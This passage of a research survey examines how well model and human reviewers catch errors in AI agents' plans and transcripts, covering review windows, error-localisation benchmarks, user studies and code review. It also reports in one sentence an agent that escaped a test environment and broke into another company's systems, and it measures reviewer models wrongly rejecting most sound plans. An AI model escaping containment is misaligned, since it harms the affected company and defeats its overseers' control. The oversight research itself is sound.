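More reasoning did not help with long windows either. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its J in retail rose from 0.289 to 0.721 at two actions but stayed near 0.03 at eight. Four worked examples in the prompt helped Llama more. At eight actions, its false rejections fell from 92% to 38%, though its catch rate also fell from 97% to 79%. The researchers attribute the change to a looser standard rather than better judgment, because the two examples of acceptance produced the whole drop in false rejections on their own. But J rose from 0.045 to 0.402, so a looser standard was part of what the reviewer needed. This test had only 26 sound cases.

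### How far the results reach

The reference plans, written by people who already knew the answers, were unusually hard to approve. When Llama reviewed correct plans drafted by an agent, it rejected 9% of one-action plans, 29% of three-action plans and 28% of eight-action plans. The agent's plans were mostly lookups, and only about 0.5% of the usable eight-action drafts ended in a write. With a correct write added after seven drafted actions, Llama rejected 12 of 13 plans. It seems to reject plans because they include an irreversible action whose supporting results it can't see, and much less because they contain eight actions.

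The strongest argument for long windows is that a reviewer can spot some errors, such as loading the orders before the customers exist, only by reading several actions together. Han and colleagues tested this with 100 retail cases, each containing a two-part error, and short windows again gave better results. But the second part was harmful on its own in all 100 cases, and Llama caught every error at every length. The reviewer never needed to see both parts, so the argument remains untested.

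The errors were also artificial. When the agent made its own mistakes, Llama's catch rate was about 10 percentage points higher when it read three actions at once instead of one, but there were only 31 cases, so the difference could be chance. Nobody tested more than eight actions at once, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Choosing a review unit

Short windows cost more. In Han and colleagues' measurements, each review used a fixed F ≈ 655 tokens for instructions and context, plus i ≈ 135 for each action. The cost per action is therefore F/L + i for a window of L actions: 790 tokens at one action, 463 at two and 217 at eight. Moving from L to a longer window L′ is worthwhile if

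F(1/L − 1/L′) ≥ λ(J(L) − J(L′))

where λ is the number of tokens per action that the deployer would pay to raise J from 0 to 1. For Llama in retail, going from two actions to eight saves 246 tokens per action and loses 0.567 of J. That is a good trade only if λ is below about 433 tokens, less than the cost of reviewing one more action separately.

The rule treats misses and false rejections as equally bad. For the three open-weight models analyzed this way, windows of one or two actions remained best in both domains as long as a false rejection counted at least 0.41 times as much as a miss. Below that ratio, longer windows sometimes did better, but they beat rejecting everything unread by at most 0.08.

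J for a single review also doesn't account for how many reviews a task needs. If any rejection stops the task, eight one-action reviews give a sound eight-action plan eight chances to be wrongly rejected. Allowing for correlated errors, the researchers projected that a sound eight-action retail plan would pass all of Llama's reviews 13% of the time with one-action windows, 56% with two-action windows and 6.5% with eight-action windows. For plans drafted by the agent, the figures were 68%, 52% and 72%, and eight-action windows were also the cheapest. Someone who cares mostly about finishing sound work might therefore choose eight-action windows for agent-drafted plans. But these projections leave out missed errors, and no one has measured J on agent-drafted plans.

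A long window also blocks fewer sound actions if the reviewer judges each action separately and the agent runs the ones that come before the first objection. In Llama's eight-action retail windows, this let 52% of sound actions go ahead, compared with 6.5% when the reviewer had to approve or reject the whole window. Both policies let through the same 1.5% of wrong final writes.

A system can time reviews by the type of action instead of after a fixed number of actions. SpecAgent, the system described in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), stops for review only before a write. A small model carries out lookups, then a larger model reviews up to six actions and sees the real results of all but the pending write. On a retail benchmark from the same family, SpecAgent completed 87.7% of tasks, compared with 88.6% for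 the large model alone and 80.4% for the small one. Stopping for review at lookups too more than tripled the number of calls to the large model and lowered the success rate. The study measured completed tasks instead of catch and false rejection rates, so it does not replicate the twin-plan experiment. The benefit also depended on the small model's competence. On a set of long business workflows, SpecAgent completed 10.5% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for the large model alone and 6.8% for the small one.

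## How well do models find the faulty step in a long agent transcript?

The reviewers in Han and colleagues' experiment judged actions without seeing the results. A reviewer of a finished run can see the results but has far more to read. Researchers usually test such reviewers on failed runs. The model is told that the run failed, reads the transcript, and names the critical error, which is the earliest decisive mistake. These tests measure only how well a model locates an error, because it never has to decide whether a run is sound. They concern transcript length, and none of them varied the depth or branching of a plan.

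### From short runs to long ones

In August 2026, *TRAJDEBUG* introduced TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 486 failed runs in which people marked the critical error. In 400 of the runs, agents served customers of an airline or a shop, taking 29 steps on average. In the other 86, agents worked on large software projects, averaging 120 steps. The researchers asked seven models to name the critical step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding it in 52.5% of the customer-service runs and 17.4% of the coding runs, where two other models tied with it. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time in the customer-service runs and 1% in the coding runs, so the lower odds of guessing right explain little of the drop in accuracy.

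The same models also judged transcripts from two older benchmarks. Who&When, from 2025, has 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. AgentDebugBench covers three other kinds of task.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 9 | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| AgentDebugBench, research questions | 29 | 30.6% | 34.7% |
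| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 52 | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| AgentDebugBench, online shopping | 52 | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDebugBench, simulated housework | 60 | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 120 | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Every existing method's accuracy fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. Length can't be the only cause, because the table shows a 22-point difference in Gemini's accuracy between research questions and customer-service runs, which have the same average length. The directly prompted models also received truncated versions of long transcripts, so they may never have seen some of the evidence.

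Newer methods show a similar decline on Who&When. Using GLM-5.2, *DeFA* (2026) found the critical step in 45.8% of runs with 11–32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33–130. The best version of the method in *FALAT* (2026) scored 46.0% on the generated systems, whose runs have at most ten steps, and 29.1% on the hand-built ones. But Wang and colleagues found that 45% of the hand-built runs ended when a provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then produced an answer that no agent had written. It may not make sense to look for an agent's decisive mistake in those runs.

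The Who&When Pro benchmark avoids some of these problems because the faulty step in each run is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and checking that the outcome changed. *DeFA* reports that accuracy generally falls with length on this benchmark too, which suggests that doubtful labels are not the whole explanation. However, these runs average only 7.5 steps.

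*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of long runs, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps from coding, terminal work, travel planning, consumer services and web browsing. The next table compares three ways of using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find the faulty step. In one, the model reads the whole transcript at once. In another, it repeatedly chooses the half that seems to contain the error. In the paper's own method, it picks out suspicious steps from each segment, rereads their original text, and checks whether an earlier instruction from one agent to another already contained the mistake.

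| Steps in the run | Runs | Read whole | Repeated halving | Nominate and reread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 23.6% |

Reading the transcript whole almost never found the faulty step beyond 130 steps. Halving did badly at every length, probably because the search can't recover after choosing the wrong half. A 156-step run takes about seven halvings, so the method's overall accuracy of 3.4% corresponds to choosing the right half only 62% of the time. The nominate-and-reread method's accuracy fell after the shortest group of transcripts, then stayed roughly level.

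Zhang and colleagues point out that the length groups contain different mixtures of tasks. The coding runs were the longest, averaging 287 steps, and the model located only 1.6% of their critical errors when it read each run whole. With nominate-and-reread it located 38.3%, its best result on any kind of task. Long transcripts can therefore be searchable, at least when agents leave written instructions for one another that help to trace an error. Length, or something that accompanies it, still mattered within some kinds of task. In travel planning and consumer services, all six methods tested did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. The number of steps between the error and the end of the run had no consistent effect.

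Stronger models scored higher but still missed most critical errors. On a 200-run subset, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of critical errors when it read transcripts whole and 30.0% with nominate-and-reread. Kimi K3 found 11.0% and 31.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 7.5% and 27.0%. The average effect of length can also hide large differences between models. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) lengthened transcripts from 2 to 64 turns in a different checking task, and two of seven models got much worse while the rest held steady or improved.

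### Many errors, one of them critical

A reviewer of a long transcript has more text to read and more mistakes to choose from. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators examined every step of 50 failed runs from the older benchmarks and agreed on 381 local errors, nearly eight per run, with more in longer runs. Only one error in each run is critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 went unrepaired but did no harm. In one, the agent counted four search results as two, and no later step used the count.

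Even a reviewer who spotted every error would therefore still have most of the work to do. They would have to set aside the errors that were repaired or harmless, which leaves about three candidates per run, and then work out which one caused the failure.

In one airline run, several problems could be mistaken for the critical error. A customer wanted to change two flights and perhaps upgrade to business class within a $200 budget. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin for every flight in a booking. Payments then failed repeatedly until the agent handed the customer to a human at the end of the 49-step run. The critical error is the offer at step 25, because withdrawing it would have prevented the payment failures, which are the most conspicuous problem.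 The agent omitted the fee earlier, but correcting that would still have left it attempting an impossible upgrade.

The system proposed in *TRAJDEBUG* lists the errors in a run, tracks whether the agent repaired each one and whether the error affected the outcome, and then chooses among those that remain. It found the critical step in 24.4% of the 86 coding runs, compared with 16.3% without the tracking stage, a difference of seven runs.

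Finding the first error is easier, since the reviewer doesn't have to judge which error caused the failure. *AgentProcessBench*, published in March 2026, tests this on 1,000 transcripts, some successful and some failed, in which people labeled 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of transcripts. The 65.8% includes some easy cases, because a model also succeeds if it flags nothing in a transcript without errors.

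The labeling rules help explain the gap. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. Suppose a ten-step run goes wrong at step 4 and never recovers, so steps 4 to 10 all count as wrong. A model that marks only steps 6 to 10 as wrong labels eight of the ten steps correctly but misidentifies the first faulty step. Its labels could show a user that the run had gone wrong, but would send the agent back to the wrong step.

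The gap between step accuracy and accuracy at finding the first error is wider on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each task set, the models' step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, while their first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash's performance dropped fairly little with reasoning but substantially without it. Even these longer runs are short for coding agents, since transcripts across the whole collection average fewer than nine labeled steps.

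### Do people agree on the faulty step?

A model can score badly because it misreads the transcript or because the choice of faulty step is debatable. Three people annotated each run in TrajErrBench. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91% of the time for customer service runs and 67% for coding runs. Corrected for chance, the figures are 0.91 and 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The coding figures overstate agreement because the researchers began with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 in which no two people chose the same step. With those runs included, pairs agreed about 52% of the time.

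Annotators disagreed more on the even longer runs of *LongRCA Bench*. When two people marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, came within five steps in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements and removed runs that remained ambiguous, but a careful person would probably also have given some of the models' "wrong" answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0% looks less poor next to the annotators' 40.3%, although the human figure measures agreement between two people on a different selection of runs.

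Models find the faulty step much more easily when they know how the run failed. While preparing TrajErrBench, the researchers gave three models the correct specification of each task and details of the failure, such as which software tests the agent's code did not pass. GPT-5.4 then agreed with the final human label in 55.8% of coding runs, compared with 10.5% when it had only the transcript and was told that the run had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on customer service runs rose from 52.5% to 76.8%. The annotators saw these models' suggestions, which may have biased the labels towards them. Still, much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what went wrong.

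An inexact diagnosis can still help. In another *TRAJDEBUG* experiment, an agent retried its failed customer-service and coding tasks with advice based on a diagnosis. Average success rose from 78.1% to 87.3% when a directly prompted model wrote the diagnosis, and to 88.9% when the more accurate system did. The experiment had no comparison with unadvised retries, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

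### Searching a record or reading it whole

A model can receive an entire transcript in one prompt, or it can use tools to open selected parts. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a detection task. Annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions for desktop work and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced examples in which the work looks competent but doesn't follow the instruction. In one 115-step recording, for example, a person draws a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle, then colors and exports the design as requested.

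The benchmark has 1,373 such tasks, 523 sound and 850 flawed, with a median of 121 steps. The table gives results for the 528 tasks that were hardest for three other models.

| Reviewer | Searching: catch rate | Searching: false rejection rate | Searching: J | Whole: catch rate | Whole: false rejection rate | Whole: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% | 28.2% | 0.618 | 80.7% | 43.6% | 0.371 |
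| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 34.4% | 0.553 | 84.7% | 30.0% | 0.547 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.1% | 32.6% | 0.385 | 47.2% | 14.1% | 0.331 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 65.4% | 24.7% | 0.407 | 61.5% | 6.2% | 0.553 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 52.2% | 22.9% | 0.293 | 43.9% | 4.8% | 0.391 |

Lù and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound runs accepted. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% when it could search the record and 68.6% when it received the whole record. Qwen 3.6 27B did better with the whole record, scoring 77.6% compared with 70.4% when it could search. On the 683 easier tasks, each model again did better with the same method.

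The comparison between giving models the whole record and having them search it changes several things at once. Models given the whole record received shrunken screenshots, and some, including the Qwen models, received four combined in each image. When searching, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and Qwen 3.6 27B only six, from recordings that typically had about 120. Qwen may have stopped searching too soon. Its balanced accuracy also varied with the search software, from 51.2% to 71.6% across three programs.

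The evidence was certainly spread through the recordings. In a separate test, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than chance. Lù and colleagues do not report accuracy by length, but the hard tasks had a median of 122 steps and the easy ones 118, so length cannot be the main reason some tasks were harder.

Records of real incidents can be far larger. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation of an agent that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence that earlier passes had missed.

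Raj and colleagues found that models searching a large record tend to settle on a plausible diagnosis early. In one set of 148 runs, with a median length of 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 20,000 tokens before giving its first answer. When the researchers prompted it three more times to look for evidence it had not examined, its score rose from 0.482 to 0.543. The score mainly reflects whether the model named the right kinds of error. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.488.

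On 50 transcripts with a median length of 286,000 tokens, prompting Opus to search further raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608, while prompting it to reconsider again had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either prompt, so it did not need the instruction to search. Scores still fell as transcripts got longer. In the longest third of transcripts, further searching did not help Opus on two of the three benchmarks with long runs.

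Extra effort can lower a model's score when it adds no new evidence. The generated runs in Who&When have a median length of 2,400 tokens, so a model can read everything before its first answer. Urging GPT-5.5 to keep searching on these runs cut its score from 0.516 to 0.437, apparently because it abandoned correct answers under pressure. On the 148-run set, taking a majority vote over four attempts by Opus lowered its score from 0.482 to 0.430. Using a larger model did not help much either. After four rounds of searching, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498 and the cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 0.505.

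### Why do models accept executed steps and reject planned ones?

The models in *AgentProcessBench* overuse the label "correct", often giving it to steps that people marked as neutral or wrong. When Qwen 3.6 27B read whole records in *AGENTHORIZON*, it rejected only 6.2% of sound runs but missed 38.5% of flawed ones. Han and colleagues' reviewers had the opposite problem and rejected nearly every sound plan of eight unexecuted actions.

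A likely explanation is that missing evidence has opposite effects in the two settings. In an unexecuted plan, a reviewer can treat each missing result as a reason to object. In a transcript, the results are there and each step usually fits the one before it, so the reviewer has to find a contradiction, perhaps between step 80 and a condition in the original request. If the reviewer overlooks it, the run appears to have worked. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions, Qwen accepted about 99% of runs, whether sound or flawed.

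Han and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. When Llama-3.3-70B was given the real results of the earlier actions, it rejected far fewer sound plans but also caught fewer flawed ones.

Some models are still too strict when they judge finished work. GPT-5.5 rejected 43.6% of the recordings without faults when it read them whole, and still rejected 28.2% when it searched them. A company that uses one model both to approve plans and to audit finished runs should therefore measure both error rates separately for each job, because a correction that improves the model's performance on one job could worsen it on the other.

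## How well do people check what an agent planned and did?

Models that review agents tend to reject plans that haven't run yet and accept work that agents have already done. In the few experiments that tested people, participants tended to accept both. These experiments varied the person's role, the display or the type of error, but not the depth, branching or length of the plan. They therefore show how often people miss errors in agents' work, but not whether people miss more errors as plans grow.

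### Checking a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. The plans had up to three levels of numbered steps, but the assistant turned each top-level step and its substeps into a single action.

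Three of the six plans were sound and three had flaws. In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. Still, about 84% of the participants who could not edit this plan trusted it to produce the right outcome. Across all six tasks, these participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, which gives a J of zero.

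That score is a little harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The agent carried out the flawed credit-card plan correctly about three quarters of the time, so many people who trusted it were right about the outcome. But the currency plan never worked unless someone edited it.

People correctly trusted sound plans or distrusted flawed ones about 50% of the time, and letting them edit the plans did not improve this. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also damaged plans that had been fine. On an alarm-setting task, success fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit the plan. Across all tasks, the assistant succeeded 54% of the time when people could change nothing, 47% when they could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only the actions, and 56% when they could do both. These differences were not statistically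 significant.

People helped most on a travel task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It made this error while choosing among search results, so nobody could have caught it by reading the plan. When participants could correct actions as they happened, success rose from about 5% to 22%.

### Checking a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows the user its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

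In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. They ended with the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. These are failure rates for the person and the agent together, and they don't show how often people missed the agent's errors, because the agent did not make the same errors in every run.

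In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

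The second study compared three ways of displaying a finished run. The Flowchart display showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display was a short text explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. The researchers made all the displays by hand, and participants could always open the full transcript. The table shows how often participants correctly judged the agent's answers.

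| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order but not whether it read them correctly. The Specification display, a list of requirements, directs attention to the answer instead. But each display had its own three tasks, so the Specification tasks may have been easier. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

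For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the transcript. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

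| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per answer, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface may have helped participants find errors faster, but it did not help them find more. According to counts worked out from the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

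The interface also seems to have made participants more confident when they missed an error. One likely reason, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, is that it put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its transcript to have met it, even if the claim was false. The evidence that confidence rose is weak, since it comes from 11 missed errors with each interface and the confidence interval almost includes zero. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

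### Where a check breaks down

A larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), examined what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. The researchers asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants were told in advance that the tests covered only basic functions.

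Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. It also doesn't count false rejections, such as needless changes to correct code.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not. The researchers used the prompts, tests and edits in each task to work out how close each participant came to this kind of check.

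| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The most common failure was checking the work but not checking anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. Simply telling people to check the work would therefore achieve little, because they already did so in more than 90% of cases.

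Participants' confidence said little about how well they had checked, averaging 4.30 in the first of two rounds when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

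Participants improved after seeing which of their first-round solutions had failed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the agent.

Alertness may fade quickly, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this effect is real, it would be a serious problem for reviews of long plans, where a reviewer may read dozens of sound steps before reaching a flawed one. But the second figure comes from only six people, and no one in the study reviewed more than six pieces of work.

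### Do better displays help?

Several teams have built displays to help reviewers find evidence in a transcript. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a graph, with a card for each subtask or sub-agent and failed actions in red. In a test, 20 participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five using VibeTrace and five using raw logs. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% correctly with the logs, taking 100 seconds.

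This is good evidence that the display makes a run easier to read, but the test leaves out most of what makes errors hard to find. With a multiple-choice question, the reader knows what to look for and sees the right answer listed. If there are four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. An excerpt also takes much less searching than a full transcript. Because participants did not have to decide whether a whole run was sound, the test cannot measure how often they would reject good work.

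The red marks are also better suited to errors that produce an error message. When one participant used VibeTrace on his own project, the three actions marked red had all produced one: a search tool had reached its usage limit, a command was too long, and the agent had called a file-writing tool it had not been given. The estimated ticket price in the aquarium task produced no error message, so it would probably have looked like any other successful step.

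A smaller study suggests that comprehension questions and open-ended searches can give quite different results. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates the records of three coding agents. Half read raw logs, and the other half used AgentStepper, which lays out a run as a conversation, summarizes each message in a sentence, and shows how the code changed after each tool call. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, participants scored 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs. But when they had to find the programming bug that had made an agent fail, they succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with the logs.

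In one of these failures, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it had changed nothing. The logs contained the success message, but AgentStepper also showed that the code was unchanged, which made the contradiction easy to see. AgentStepper may have helped people find more errors because it gave them evidence that did not depend on the agent's account. The interface with green ticks, which repeated the agent's account in a more convincing form, did not help them find more.

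The comparison is tentative. Hutter and Pradel report the difference in bug finding as statistically significant, but an exact test on the combined attempts gives a p-value of about 0.07, even before accounting for each person making two attempts. Participants also knew that the agent had failed, so the study tested whether they could locate a bug, not whether they would notice that something had gone wrong.

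### What developers do in practice

People in these experiments had to review the work in front of them, whereas developers at their jobs decide for themselves what to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one company, in July and August 2025. The interviews describe the users' habits but do not measure how many errors the users miss.

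Many of the developers put much of their effort in before the agent started. They drafted plans with it, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote a key piece of the code themselves. They also split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that editing plans did little good, but its participants edited plans for tasks that someone else had chosen, while the developers knew their own projects and could go back and forth with the agent several times.

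The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so the habit may not suit longer runs. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. When they found a mistake partway through, correcting the agent often failed, and they had to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

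Afterwards, they relied on shortcuts. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done and paid less attention to the execution if the plan looked right. This shortcut would miss any step where the agent departed from the plan, and any error caused by an observation the plan could not anticipate. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though some said this check was only as good as the tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, all the code with silent defects passed its tests.

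Other developers skimmed the agent's explanation, its list of changes or the names of the functions it had written. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal a refund that the code fails to subtract. When the code used a language or library they did not know, some trusted the agent. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This check is useful only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

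Some developers reviewed agents' code carefully. One read and approved every line because colleagues might need him to know exactly how the code worked. Others were strict about changes to existing systems but let agents work freely on prototypes. Careful review took a lot of time, partly because developers took longer to understand code they had not written. When an agent fixed one fault, it sometimes changed other parts of the code unnecessarily, so developers felt they had to review all of it again after each correction.

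## What does code review show about large and scattered changes?

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees the added and deleted lines, file by file, and can comment on them, ask for corrections or approve the change.

A change can be hard to review because it has many lines, because it touches many files or directories, or because the reviewer reaches the faulty file late. The number of lines corresponds roughly to a plan's length, and the number of files or directories to its width. In real projects the three occur together, since a change with more lines usually touches more files, and the reviewer then reaches more of them late. Most of the studies measure the defects reviewers catch or the comments they write, and few count false alarms.

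### Lines changed

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers took the changes from the editor's history and planted extra defects in them. The reviewers did not know the program and had no time limit.

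| Change | Files | Lines shown | Average time | Time per line | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 8.5 min | 16 s | 59% |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 23.9 min | 3 s | 35% |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 26.9 min | 7 s | 35% |

The three changes contained different defects, so the researchers also compared a single kind of defect, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers found this defect 76% of the time in the small change and, on average, 35% of the time in large change A, which contained two of them. The effect size, Cohen's g, is calculated only from reviewers who found one of the two compared defects and missed the other. It is 0 if they split evenly and 0.5 if they all found the same one. It was between 0.41 and 0.50 in the four comparisons, which counts as large.

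Reviewers' catch rate for this one kind of defect fell by more than half, so they did worse than the baseline calculated earlier, which holds the catch rate constant.

Haste probably explains much of the drop. Change A had 16 times as many lines as the small change, but reviewers spent less than three times as long on it. Under the earlier search model of a reviewer with limited time, such a cut in time per line would lower a 76% catch rate to about 22%. The reviewers did better than that, perhaps because much of change A was moved code, which they could skim.

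The number of lines can't be the only factor, because reviewers found the same share of defects in change A as in change B, which had half as many lines but more complex logic. The large changes also touched more files than the small one, so the experiment does not separate the effects of size and spread. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but tiredness seems to have mattered little, because reviewers found the swapped arguments about as often when change A came last as when it came second.

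Evidence from everyday work is less direct. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) analyzed 8,329 reviews from a project that builds an operating system for routers and switches. Larger changes took longer to get through review, involved a smaller share of the invited reviewers and received fewer comments per 100 lines. The paper's test statistics imply that size accounts for about 21% of the variation in how reviews rank by duration, 8% by participation and 43% by each reviewer's comments per 100 lines.

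The last figure overstates the effect because an approval counts as a comment. A bare approval counts as 10 comments per 100 lines on a ten-line change but 0.1 on a 1,000-line change, even if the reviewer read both with equal care. The study did not measure how many defects reviewers found.

Rules about the size of a change come from practice and are not evidence of how many defects reviewers miss. According to Google's guidance for developers, about 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) asked 75 practitioners for the largest review they would accept, and the median answer was 800 lines. Baum and colleagues' reviewers missed about two thirds of the defects in a change of only 233 lines, although the code was unfamiliar to them.

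### Files and directories touched

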